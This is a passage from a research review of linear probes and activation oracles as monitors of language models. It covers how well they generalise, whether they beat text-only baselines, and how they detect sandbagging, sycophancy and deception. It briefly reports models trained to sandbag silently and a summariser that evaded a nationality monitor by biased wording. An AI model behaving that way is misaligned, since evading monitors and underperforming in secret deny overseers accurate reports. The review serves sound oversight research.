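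The word "orthogonal" in the paper's title is too strong, because a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. Two random directions in this 3,584-dimensional space usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so the probes' directions do overlap, but often too little to be useful. If the right direction for a new task gave an AUROC of 0.85, and the activations were equally noisy in every direction, a probe with a cosine of 0.4 to that direction would keep 40% of the separation between right and wrong answers and have an AUROC of about 0.66. Real activations are not that simple, but this result is close to many of the scores above.

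Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, using a penalty on weight size that sets most weights to exactly zero. The remaining weights show which of the 3,584 numbers a probe uses. For most pairs of tasks, the two probes shared less than 15% of the numbers they used, while the probes for pairs that transferred well shared more than 30%. This is weaker evidence than the cosines, because two sparse probes can use different numbers and still detect the same thing. When several numbers carry the same information, a sparse probe may keep any one of them.

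Probes trained on six datasets did much worse on a seventh than a probe trained for it. Even the best weighted combination of the six datasets' probe directions, chosen using labels from the seventh, fell short. A system that used a gate to send each activation to some of 16 small neural networks did no better than a linear probe. A probe trained on all seven datasets came close to the task-specific probes, so one probe can serve several tasks if its training data include all of them.

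Choosing the cut-off more carefully did not solve the problem either. Azizian and colleagues tried to limit the share of wrong answers accepted as correct to 30%. On unfamiliar tasks, the ordinary cut-off accepted 34% of wrong answers on average, and 69% or more in the worst fifth of cases. A method designed for multiple tasks lowered the average to 9%, but it recognised only 24% of the correct answers.

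A new dataset usually differs from the old one in several ways at once. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) tried to separate the effects of these differences. They took 500 medical exam questions and had a language model rewrite each in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's plain words, a doctor's shorthand and internet slang. Probes trained on the textbook versions lost about 0.10 AUROC on the other styles and 0.03 on unfamiliar medical specialties. They lost 0.12 and 0.21 on two other collections of medical exam questions.

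Rewriting questions from the harder collection in the original format did not explain the larger loss, which suggests that the probes had partly learned something specific to their training dataset. The loss from style may be understated, though, because Mishra and colleagues used the test results to pick the best layer for each style, while the tests on other collections used a layer fixed in advance.

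Changing how a probe represents its input sometimes helps it work on new datasets. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) describes each activation by its angles to the activations of a few hundred fixed examples, called anchors. Within the same model, ordinary probes trained on one set of mathematics problems had an AUROC of 0.63 on another set, while anchored probes had 0.75. For detecting unsafe free-text responses, however, both kinds had an AUROC of 0.78 when tested on a different dataset from the one they were trained on. Ordinary probes had scored 0.97 and 0.89 on their own training datasets, so anchors did not reduce the drop in performance on open-ended text.

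### Sensitivity to the wording of prompts

The wording of a prompt can affect which direction a probe finds, even when the task stays the same. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied probes for evaluation awareness, a model's apparent recognition that it is being tested. Each probe direction was the difference between average activations under two kinds of prompt, one announcing a test and the other suggesting ordinary use. Noël wrote six versions of each kind, combined them into 36 pairs, and used the same task text with every pair.

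Two directions had a cosine of 0.9995 when they were found with the same pair of wordings but different tasks, and 0.37 when the wordings differed. The choice of wording also determined whether larger models seemed more or less aware of being tested. Across three of the pairs, the correlation between model size and apparent awareness ranged from −0.82 to 0.94. More test items would not have revealed this problem, because the result was very stable for any one wording.

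*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that probes for evaluation awareness mostly responded to the structured format of benchmarks and failed to generalise across free-form prompts. These probes do not measure truthfulness, but researchers build truth directions in the same way, and a benchmark usually puts all its questions in the same format.

Bakker and Louizos found a smaller effect. When they replaced their usual trivia prompt with a minimal one, the AUROC of probes transferred from another model changed by only about 0.01, while that of probes trained on the same model fell more. The task was still multiple choice, so this result doesn't show that probes work on the variety of real requests.

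### Code, where tests supply the labels

Computer programs are open-ended text, since two correct programs can look completely different. Unlike most open-ended text, though, they can be labeled exactly by running them against a set of tests. In the master's thesis *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Klassert (2026) trained probes on more than 10,000 programs from each of four open models. Most of the probes were sets of decision trees, which did about as well as small neural networks.

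On LiveCodeBench, a set of algorithm problems, the best single-token probes had AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90, depending on the model. On BigCodeBench, a harder benchmark where programs must use software libraries correctly, they had AUROCs of only 0.64 to 0.73 with the shorter of two prompt formats, even though its labels are exact.

The transfer results, again with the shorter prompts, were these:

| Training → test | AUROC | Loss compared with training on the test benchmark |
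|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench → BigCodeBench | 0.58–0.65 | 0.04–0.12 |
| BigCodeBench → LiveCodeBench | 0.73–0.82 | 0.08–0.13 |

These losses are smaller than the 0.19 drop for last-token activations when Srey and colleagues changed the type of task. But both of Klassert's benchmarks require writing programs, so it is fairer to compare these losses with those on a new benchmark of the same type, where activations lost very little. The scores are also somewhat inflated because Klassert reports the best of six token choices for each test. Leaving out one area of programming, such as cryptography, lowered scores by at most about 0.02 on average.

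The probes may partly detect how hard a problem is. On LiveCodeBench, which mixes easy and hard problems, they had AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.86 using only the first token of the response, before the model had written any code that could contain a bug. The AUROCs rose by the end of the code, which suggests that the program itself adds information.

Finding the faulty line was harder. Klassert repaired incorrect programs automatically and labelled the changed lines as faulty. When correct and incorrect programs were mixed, AUROCs were between 0.72 and 0.76, and the flags were unreliable even with a tuned cut-off. When the program was known to be wrong, the three lines that the probe rated most suspicious included a faulty one in 81% of cases with the best setup. That could help a programmer who already has a failing test.

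### A starting point or too weak to use

Srey and colleagues present benchmark-trained probes as a baseline that developers can use immediately and adapt later with labels from their own domain. Their results on the first set of biographies give this some support. The best probe trained on 256 claims from that set beat the best benchmark-trained probe by only about 0.04 AUROC on Qwen3-8B and Gemma, and the two tied on Llama. Random errors in the labels may make every method look worse than it is.

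Srey and colleagues did not test whether starting with a benchmark-trained probe saves work later by requiring fewer new labels than training one from scratch. Across the eight other domains, the best benchmark-trained probe beat the best training-free score by less than 0.01 on Qwen3-8B and Llama, and trailed it by about 0.01 on Gemma. Someone with no labels could use entropy to decide which claims to check first and get about the same ranking.

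A probe is easier to justify when labels from the target domain are available, as they were for Obeso and colleagues' long answers and Klassert's algorithm problems. On open-ended text about unfamiliar subjects, probes trained on benchmarks can roughly rank claims by how likely they are to be wrong, but they miss too many errors for anyone to treat an unflagged claim as checked.

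## Whether a probe tells more than the visible text

Faults in free text are often visible in the text itself, so a probe's high AUROC isn't enough to show that the model has hidden knowledge. Showing that requires comparing the probe with predictors that don't use the activations.

"Hidden knowledge" can mean that a model's activations contain information its output doesn't express, or that they contain privileged information, which nobody could recover from the text the model read or wrote. For example, a small model's activations might indicate that an argument is invalid even though the model answers that it is valid. That information is hidden in the first sense, but it isn't privileged, because a logician could reach the same verdict from the argument itself.

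A probe that only picks up what a careful reader would notice can still be useful as a monitor, since it takes far less compute to run than a second language model. But a probe meant to catch a model that hides something from its readers has to detect what those readers would miss.

### Visible features of written answers

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, tested probes on logic problems in which a language model reads a list of premises and writes the conclusion in its own words. Two other language models graded the conclusions and agreed with each other at least 99% of the time. The researchers compared the probes with a surface baseline, a predictor that sees only visible features of the text. It used ten features, including measures of the answer's length, format and completeness. The AUROCs below measure transfer to problems outside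 the training data:

| Labels | Ten visible features | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword overlap | 0.870 | 0.856 |
| Language models, strict grading (4B model) | 0.947 | 0.818 |
| Language models, lenient grading (4B model) | 0.970 | 0.837 |

Combining the activations with the visible features brought no improvement, because these small models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which are easy to spot from length and format. A stronger model that wrote complete, fluent but wrong conclusions would leave fewer such clues, so the surface baseline might not do as well.

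The keyword labels in the top row depend on how many words an answer shares with the reference conclusion. When the two language models graded the answers instead, the share of strictly correct answers fell from 15.7% to 5.5%, so at least 65% of the answers that the keyword method accepted were wrong by the stricter standard.

As with ROUGE-L, labels like these can create a signal that looks internal, because activations contain information about length and vocabulary. A probe that relies on that information can even pass a transfer test, because the same faulty rule labels the new problems.

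A probe that reads the activations before the answer begins can't use flaws in the answer, but it can use the difficulty of the problem. Villuri and colleagues built a baseline from four features of the problem, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, and it beat every probe at that position. They leave open whether the activations contain more than the visible text, but conclude that this kind of experiment can't show that they do while the text explains the result equally well.

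### A model that always answers yes

To remove the clues in the written answer, Villuri and colleagues switched to a task with a one-word reply. The model reads the premises and a proposed conclusion, then answers YES or NO to whether the conclusion follows. They used 30 logical structures, each written out for 20 subjects, for 600 problems in total. Each problem had a true conclusion and a false one that differed by a single edit, such as a negation or two swapped nouns.

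Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all 1,200 questions and so scored 50%. A linear probe on its activations had an AUROC of 0.964, even though each test used a logical structure absent from the probe's training data.

Most of this apparently hidden knowledge was also present in the model's output scores. The YES−NO score is the difference between the model's logits z (its raw token scores) for the two words:

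m = z_YES − z_NO

If the model can choose only between these two words, it answers YES whenever m is above zero. This score needs no training, and it ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887. It has the same form as a linear probe's score, since m = u·h, where h is the last layer's activation and u is the difference between the model's weight vectors for the two words.

A good ranking can still produce useless answers if the threshold is in the wrong place, as with the badly calibrated probe described earlier. All 1,200 of Qwen3-0.6B's scores were positive, with a mean 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so the model answered YES even to the conclusions it ranked lowest.

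Villuri and colleagues chose a new threshold using 29 of the 30 logical structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each structure. The threshold was about 2.93, and accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Setting the threshold at the median score worked just as well, but only because they knew that half the conclusions were valid.

The 81% is about the highest accuracy possible with this ranking. If the scores for valid and invalid conclusions follow normal distributions with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.887 corresponds to a best accuracy of about 80%, and the probe's 0.964 to about 90%. The probe's actual accuracy was 89.8%. Moving the threshold therefore closed about three-quarters of the accuracy gap between the model's answers and the probe.

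Showing the model four worked examples had nearly the same effect as moving the threshold. The mean score fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, the ranking of the conclusions stayed broadly the same, and accuracy was 81.4%. Letting the model reason in writing before it answered raised accuracy to 90.2%, about the same as the probe's. The base model already had the bias towards YES, so assistant training did not create it.

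Larger models had little left for a probe to add:

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model's answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| AUROC of the YES−NO score | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The 8B model's answers were worse than the 4B model's because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. Reading the YES−NO score directly also avoids this problem.

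Changing the threshold can't fix a wrong ranking. When Villuri and colleagues told the 4B model to answer with the letters A and B instead of words, the AUROC fell as low as 0.03 for one order of the options. The model had almost perfectly reversed the meanings of the two letters.

In another task, the model had to judge where an ant would end up after a series of moves on a grid. With two or three moves, the AUROC was 0.587 for the 0.6B model's YES−NO score and 0.704 for the probe. This gap is larger than the one on the logic problems, so the output doesn't always contain most of what a probe can find. With four to six moves, neither the score nor the probe did much better than guessing.

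The probe's success on the logic problems also came partly from how plausible each conclusion sounded. A probe given only the conclusion, without the premises, still had an AUROC of 0.817. For false conclusions made by swapping roles within the sentence, the AUROC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, so the model did compute something about whether the conclusion followed. None of this information goes beyond the visible text, because the premises and the conclusion determine the right answer.

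All of these problems are synthetic and in English, and the models have at most 8 billion parameters. The YES−NO score also depends on the yes/no format. A four-paragraph essay has no such pair of tokens, although a researcher can create one by adding a question at the end, as Tillman and Mossing did.

### Text that gives the behaviour away

In safety research, the instructions or the model's written reasoning often reveal the behavior a probe is meant to detect. For example, a prompt might tell the model to do badly on a test, or the model might write that it intends to. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tests how such text affects probes for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias. Filtering it out lowered the probes' AUROC by 0.08 to 0.38.

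Filtering is an imperfect test because activations can draw on earlier tokens, so leaving an instruction to underperform out of the probe's input doesn't necessarily remove its influence on later activations. The researchers therefore also trained models to show the behaviour without mentioning it. On these models, the probes' AUROC was 0.58 for bias and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.74 and 0.89 in the unfiltered tests. Some of this decline may come from the extra training, which could have changed more than what the models wrote.

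*The Illusion of Intent* reports an even larger drop for probes that detect malicious requests. When the researchers removed the words that best predicted the label, AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10, which shows that the probes relied on those words. But a probe with no information left would score about 0.5, so something in the edited text still separated the two classes, in the opposite direction.

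Test data can also separate a property from its visible signs. In ordinary benchmark data, a prompt's format and genre are closely tied to whether it is a test. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* uses a two-by-two design that partly controls for both.

### Signals that simple text classifiers miss

Some studies find a signal in the activations that simple text classifiers don't detect. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a probe reads the activations at the first step of a model's written reasoning and predicts whether the reasoning will fail. Its AUROC was 0.787, almost as high as with the full reasoning. A classifier trained on the words of that first step scored 0.197 lower.

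The comparison favours the probe, because the activations can also contain information about the question. If hard questions cause more errors, some of the difference may reflect the question's difficulty. The text classifier was also weak. It used TF-IDF, which counts words and gives more weight to rare ones, so it couldn't capture the argument.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) includes the prompt in its text baseline. It predicts whether the eventual answer will be correct in 412 responses that had not stated an answer within their first 48 tokens. Predictions from the activations had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.641 for TF-IDF on the prompt and those 48 tokens, and 0.515 for surface features. Only 45 of the answers were wrong, so the size of the lead over TF-IDF is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.032 to 0.206.

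A language model fine-tuned to read the same text was a stronger baseline, and across questions the activations did not outperform every method that used only the visible text. Some signal remained when the paper compared two answers to the same question, and differences in difficulty between questions can't explain it.

Results also differ between models. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) used a probe to read the activation at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and compared it with four baselines. These baselines used features of the question, such as its words, its subject and how hard an annotator expected it to be.

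On a set of 784 questions, the probe for Qwen3-1.7B beat the best baseline by at most 3 percentage points in predicting whether the answer would be correct, which is within the noise. The probe for Llama 3.2 3B led by 21 to 25 points on two other sets of questions. Kazei notes that Llama's developers trained it to refuse questions it had been answering confidently and wrongly. Kazei found no mention of similar training in the reports on the other models.

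The probe did better at predicting whether Qwen would refuse a question or answer it wrongly, beating the best baseline by 7.4 points. But the activation it read comes just before the model generates its first token. The model's output probabilities at that point may already favour the opening words of a refusal, and none of Kazei's four baselines used those probabilities.

### Factual knowledge that the output doesn't show

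The best evidence that activations can contain more information than the output comes from *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025). They asked three open models roughly 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book or which company made a product. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers, added the correct one if it was missing, and had a language model label every answer as right or wrong.

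They define knowledge of a fact by how well a score ranks these answers:

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer)

K is calculated separately for each question and then averaged. It resembles AUROC, but AUROC usually also compares answers to different questions, so a detector can do well by recognising hard questions. That doesn't help with K, because K only compares answers to the same question.

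Gekhman and colleagues compared a linear probe with three scores from the model's output. The scores were the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and P(True), the probability that the model outputs "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. P(True) was always the best of the three.

One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. The models' candidate answers included two correct ones, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, which made eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer to rank. For Gemma 2 9B, the probability of writing each answer ranked three pairs correctly, because the model strongly favoured "BMW". P(True) ranked five correctly. One of its three failures was a tie, which K counts as a failure, because "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" both scored 0.980. The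 probe ranked all eight pairs correctly.

Over all questions, the probe's K was on average 40% higher than the best output score's K. This is a relative difference, so it could mean a rise from 0.50 to 0.70. The difference was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama-3-8B.

For about 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. If the correct answer had always been among the candidates, accuracy would have been 32.0%.

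### Whether the two results conflict

A badly placed threshold can't explain Gekhman and colleagues' result, because adding the same number to every answer's score leaves the order of the answers, and therefore K, unchanged. Their comparison also includes P(True), which is closely related to the YES−NO score, the baseline that worked so well for Villuri and colleagues.

The difference may come from the task. A model can work out from the text whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but it has to retrieve the maker of a bus from memory. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, found a similar divide between facts and mathematics. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's activations or those of another model that read the same question.

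On complete test sets, a model's own activations gave little or no advantage over the best alternative. But the models were right or wrong on the same questions about 75% to 80% of the time, so a sign that one model would succeed was also a good sign that the other would. Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. There, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions but still none on mathematics.

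This is evidence of some privileged information about factual recall, but the 5% probably overstates its value on ordinary questions. When two models disagree, any sign in the other model's activations that it will succeed points to the wrong prediction, which puts a probe that reads those activations at a disadvantage.

The size of the gap also depends on how researchers measure what the output contains. In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on three multiple-choice benchmarks of general knowledge, 36 combinations in all. They used 50 labelled questions to compute the difference between average activations for right and wrong answers, then used that difference to pick an answer. This method beat scoring each answer by its probability as text in 34 combinations, but in all 36 it lost by 3.4 to 26.0 points to the best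 method that let the model choose among lettered options.

Gekhman and colleagues computed each output score from one answer at a time, so the model never compared the candidates side by side. Such a comparison might have narrowed the gap between the probe and the output scores. They also trained the probe on about 2,000 labelled questions about the same four kinds of fact, while P(True) had no training. A classifier trained on the text of the questions and answers would have shown how much this training helped.

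Armstrong and colleagues did find one benchmark, TruthfulQA, where the activations did better than the output, in 11 of 12 models and by up to 41.3 points. But a direction computed from the answers without the questions was 96% as accurate, so most of the advantage seems to come from something about the answers, such as whether they sound like common misconceptions.

The two results are compatible, but neither supports its broadest reading. Villuri and colleagues say that most of what earlier work called hidden knowledge is already in the output scores, but they show this only for yes/no questions about logic, not for recalling facts. Gekhman and colleagues show that a probe can rank factual answers better than the output scores they tried. Most of the information the probe uses isn't privileged, because anyone who knows the relevant fact, such as who makes the Volvo B58, could rank the answers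 too.

### Deception and missing ground truth

A factual error can be checked against a correct answer, but deception depends on what a model believes and intends, so the same sentence could be a lie, a mistake or a line in a story. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have the examples they need to test a detector for strategic deception, in which a model tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something.

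A model can mislead by reflex. If researchers train it to give wrong answers to users called Alice, it may react to the name without trying to make Alice believe anything. Smith and colleagues also discuss a model that learned to summarise loan applications in a biased way. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, so the model instead described applicants of certain nationalities more critically. This could be a plan to get past the monitor or just a habit of wording, and the summaries would look the same either way.

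Many tests of deception also involve role-play. In one, the model is a secret agent guarding documents, and the President asks about a security breach that the agent has reason to hide. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, but it surrounded the reply with descriptions of the agent's rigid posture and steady voice. The benchmark would label this dishonest, although the model seems to have treated the prompt as a writing exercise.

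A prompt may change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very difficult to make Gemini drop the claim, whereas telling it to stop roleplaying almost always made it drop the benchmark's fictional roles. So a model's false claim to be Qwen may not be a lie, even if the model identifies itself correctly elsewhere.

One way to avoid these problems is to label a response as deceptive only when the model's written reasoning contains a stated intention to deceive. Smith and colleagues consider this sound for current models but incomplete. A probe tested on such labels might detect only deception that is written out in the reasoning, which another language model could find by reading it. Researchers still need to establish what the model believes in order to detect statements it knows to be false, whatever its intentions.

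The low sandbagging score on the specially trained models is ambiguous in the same way. If those models underperform automatically, their activations may contain no plan for a probe to detect.

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) show how much the labels can vary in practice. They asked models questions neutrally and then under pressure, and treated a changed answer as a possible lie. When GPT-5 reviewed the cases with full information, about 25% of the labels changed, and in one category 46% did. Hopkins and colleagues say they find it hard to trust even their best labels.

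The researchers then fine-tuned language models to detect the lies. This raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on types of lie that appeared in training, but on new types AUROC was only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. These detectors weren't probes, but a probe trained on the same labels would have the same problem with ground truth.

A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, scored 0.98 to 0.99 when it was simply asked whether there was a lie. So most of these lies are probably visible in the transcripts, some of which contain an instruction to lie. A probe could score very well on such data without detecting any concealed intention.

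### Baselines for a probe on free text

A probe on free text should beat several predictors that don't use the target model's activations:

| Baseline | What it uses | What a tie would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Surface features | Length, format, completeness | The failure is obvious from the shape of the response |
| Difficulty | Subject, prompt length, number of steps | The probe has learned which prompts are hard |
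| Text classifier | Words in the prompt and response | Particular words give the label away |
| LLM judge | The full text | A good reader could do as well |
| Output scores | Token probabilities, P(True), or the YES−NO score with a fitted threshold | The model's output already contains the information |
| Probe on another model | Another model's activations for the same text | The information isn't specific to the target model |

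The LLM judge is the most important of these baselines for detecting something the text conceals, but output scores matter more for showing that a model encodes information that it leaves out of its output. In either case, the baselines must use the same labels and the same training and test split as the probe. A baseline that learns from labels should get as many as the probe does.

Beating each baseline separately isn't enough, because several weak clues can add up to a strong one. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, therefore combined five kinds of information: the identity of the answer, its surface form, its full text, signals from generation such as token probabilities and agreement between samples, and the prompt. They measured what activations add to this combined baseline:

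gain = AUROC(baseline + activations) − AUROC(baseline)

On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, the gain from the activations was 0.029 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.060 for Llama-3.1-8B. Adding Llama's full response to its baseline reduced its gain to 0.039. On an open-ended task, the gains were only 0.002 and 0.004, even though the activations alone did better there than on multiple choice.

The open-ended task was to give the catalogue number of a type of cyberattack or software weakness, and a response counted as wrong if it contained a number that doesn't exist. The same invented number could appear in both the training and test data, so a classifier could memorise it. A classifier given only the numbers had an AUROC of 0.983 for Qwen, so a probe could have added at most 0.017. The tiny gains on this task are weak evidence about essays, where there is no catalogue to memorise and a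 classifier that uses only the visible text may miss more errors.

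## Language models trained to answer questions about activations

Every new property needs its own trained probe, even with Tillman and Mossing's appended questions. A verbalizer is a language model that takes in an activation and writes text about it, so a single verbalizer can answer many questions without a list of possible answers prepared in advance.

The verbalizer's output is also free text, so it is hard to label too. Someone has to judge whether it is correct, without a reference answer for what the activations represent.

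### Placing an activation in another prompt

The simplest verbalizer is the target model itself, with no extra training. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu et al., 2024) uses patching, as Marks and Tegmark did, to copy an activation from one prompt into another. Suppose the second prompt is "The capital of X is" and the activation pasted over X came from the word "France". If the model continues with "Paris", it has decoded a fact about France from the activation. The model can continue with any word, so there is no limit on the possible answers.

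This method clearly beat trained probes on six of 12 tasks that involved recalling facts or common knowledge, and did about as well on five others. It can also show how an interpretation changes from layer to layer. Given activations from the last word of "Alexander the Great", the model first described Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and finally Alexander.

The pasted activation does not have to contain the answer. It may only identify France, and the later layers may then supply Paris. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Strong probes have it too, but it is larger here because the classifier is a whole language model.

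*SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) also uses a model without extra training, which answers questions about its own activations as if they were a passage of text. But a model's ordinary training does not prepare it to describe activations pasted into its prompt. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) therefore trains a copy of the model for this task. The training examples come from conversations in which the target model has been given an instruction, such as to act like a pirate. Each example pairs activations from a conversation with a question about the model's behaviour and the correct answer. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, this training addresses the lack of preparation, but it is uncertain how well the skill generalises to other kinds of information.

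### How an activation oracle works

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained verbalizers on a much wider mix of questions, hoping the verbalizers would learn to answer questions unlike any in the training data. They call these verbalizers activation oracles.

Take the false statement "The city of Paris is in Italy." The target model, here Qwen3-8B, reads it, and the researcher stores the activation v for the word "Italy" at layer 18 of 36. The oracle then gets a prompt of its own:

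Layer 18: ? Is this statement true?

The first question mark is a placeholder for the activation. With several activations, the prompt has one placeholder for each. The oracle processes this prompt normally through its first two layers, which gives the placeholder an activation h. The stored activation is then added to it:

h′ = h + |h| · v / |v|

Suppose h has length 10 and v has length 200. The formula shrinks v to length 10 and adds the result, v/20, to h. This keeps the direction of v but discards its length. Adding works better than overwriting h, which caused activations at the placeholder to grow about 100,000-fold during training. The oracle's other 34 layers then process the prompt with h′ in place, and the oracle produces its answer without having the sentence about Paris in its prompt.

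The oracle is a copy of the target model with LoRA matrices added, so its activations have the same size as v. The loss is the usual one for language models, applied to the n tokens of the correct answer:

L = −[log P(y₁) + log P(y₂) + … + log P(yₙ)]

The probability the oracle assigns to each token depends on its prompt, the added activations and the earlier tokens of the answer. If the correct answer is "No" and the oracle gives it a probability of 0.6, the loss is 0.51. If the oracle assigns probability only to "Yes" and "No", this loss is the same as a probe's logistic loss. For an answer such as "Formal and professional", the loss depends on every word, so a good paraphrase can have a high loss.

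A researcher can reuse v to ask whether the sentence is in the present tense. Both of these questions resemble ones in the oracle's training data, which had about a million examples:

| Task | Examples | Where the answers come from |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the text just before or after the activations | 600,000 | Web pages and chat logs |
| Answer a yes/no question about a text | 336,000 | Seven labelled datasets, including Marks and Tegmark's true/false statements |
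| Answer a question about the model's instructions | 64,000 | The data from *LatentQA* |

The first task needs no labels, so it can use any text. Training took about 10 hours on one H100 chip for Qwen3-8B.

### Tests far from the training data

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models fine-tuned to withhold information. The oracles had not been trained on activations from any fine-tuned model. In the Taboo test, each of 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B gives hints about a secret word, such as "moon", but never writes it. The researchers demanded the word from the target model, which didn't reveal it. They then gave the oracle the activations from this exchange and asked it for the word. The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations.

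In a second test, Llama-3.3-70B follows a hidden instruction written in its prompt in base64, a standard text encoding. Anyone can decode base64, so the instruction is in the visible text. The oracle recovered it 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. In a third test, the oracle was about 97% accurate at identifying which gender a model assumed its user to be.

The oracle compared less favourably with methods that don't read activations. The best of these, which has the target model continue a sentence such as "The secret is...", beat the oracle on one of the three tests.

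Another test, adapted from one of whether verbalizers report privileged information, used models fine-tuned on facts about 100 fictional people, such as their favourite food. The target model read only "My name is" and a name, and the facts were shuffled so that the name gave no clue to them. The oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, up from 5% without training, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. When asked directly, the open models answered more than 80% of questions about these facts correctly, but they were right only about 55% of the time on yes/no versions. It is therefore unclear how much of this knowledge the activations contained.

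The oracles also interpreted the difference between a model's activations before and after it was fine-tuned on bad advice about a subject such as finance. An AI agent that used these interpretations to work out what had changed scored 2 out of 5 on average, the same as with an earlier method that needs tuning for each task. A score of 2 meant the agent had named the subject of the advice. A higher score was impossible for most of these models because they behaved too normally outside that subject.

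Only one small experiment tested the oracle on errors in a long answer. Qwen3-8B described the film *Her* and got three of 14 details wrong. The oracle flagged three statements, two of which were wrong, and asking Qwen3-8B about its own statements worked about as well. One answer is far too little evidence to compare the methods, but Karvonen and colleagues decided not to pursue this use because it showed no clear advantage over prompting.

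Auditors who use an oracle also have to choose which tokens to read. On the Taboo test, an oracle trained only on questions about instructions was right 4.4% of the time when given every activation in the prompt, and 21.6% of the time when given only the activation at the token that opens the model's reply. An auditor who doesn't know the secret can't choose the tokens by comparing accuracy.

### Vague answers and reconstructed text

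The released oracles did worse on tasks closer to safety monitoring. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) asked an oracle 77 questions about a model's written reasoning on maths, physics and logic problems. A language model judged 49.4% of the oracle's answers to be vague or generic. An answer such as "the model is uncertain about its calculation" is uninformative and hard to prove wrong.

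Even when the oracle gives a specific answer, it may have reconstructed the text around the activation and answered from that, because most of its training consists of predicting nearby text. Jakkli and colleagues call this text inversion. The answer can be correct, but someone could also have given it by reading the original text.

One test of an oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about a target model's activations, used identical phrases from two situations. In one, the target model was solving a complete problem, and in the other, the problem was missing a vital piece of information. The phrases, such as "That means we only need to", didn't reveal which situation they came from. The oracle gave both versions of a phrase the same classification in 53 of 54 cases, and it never correctly identified what was missing.

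The oracle can also answer from its own knowledge. When asked about topics censored in China, it sometimes revealed more without activations than with them. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, a workshop version of the same work, recommends also running every test without activations.

One of the poor results is disputed. The oracle had to recognise when the target model had changed its answer to suit the user without mentioning this in its reasoning. Its AUROC was 0.60, compared with 0.77 for a probe that Jakkli and colleagues tested on its own training data. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, attribute the oracle's weak performance on such tasks largely to a badly placed threshold. On their own sycophancy task, an oracle answered "No" so often that its accuracy was 0.50, but the difference between its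 scores for "Yes" and "No" had an AUROC of 0.83. The small Qwen model that answered YES to every logic problem had the same fault.

Moving a threshold doesn't change AUROC, so it doesn't fully explain the earlier result of 0.60 unless that figure was calculated from the yes/no answers rather than the scores behind them. But with only ten examples of each kind, the uncertainty range around 0.60 is about 0.35 to 0.85, so the two results may not conflict.

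Bauer and colleagues also changed the training questions. A language model splits the target model's written reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. On their benchmark, where 0 is chance, this change alone raised the oracle's score from 0.244 to 0.310. Together with other changes, such as reading five layers instead of one, it raised the score to 0.435. The answers became less vague, though Bauer and colleagues call the gains in capability marginal. When they trained oracles further on a set of narrow tasks, the oracles never beat simple linear probes.

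### Five measures of confidence

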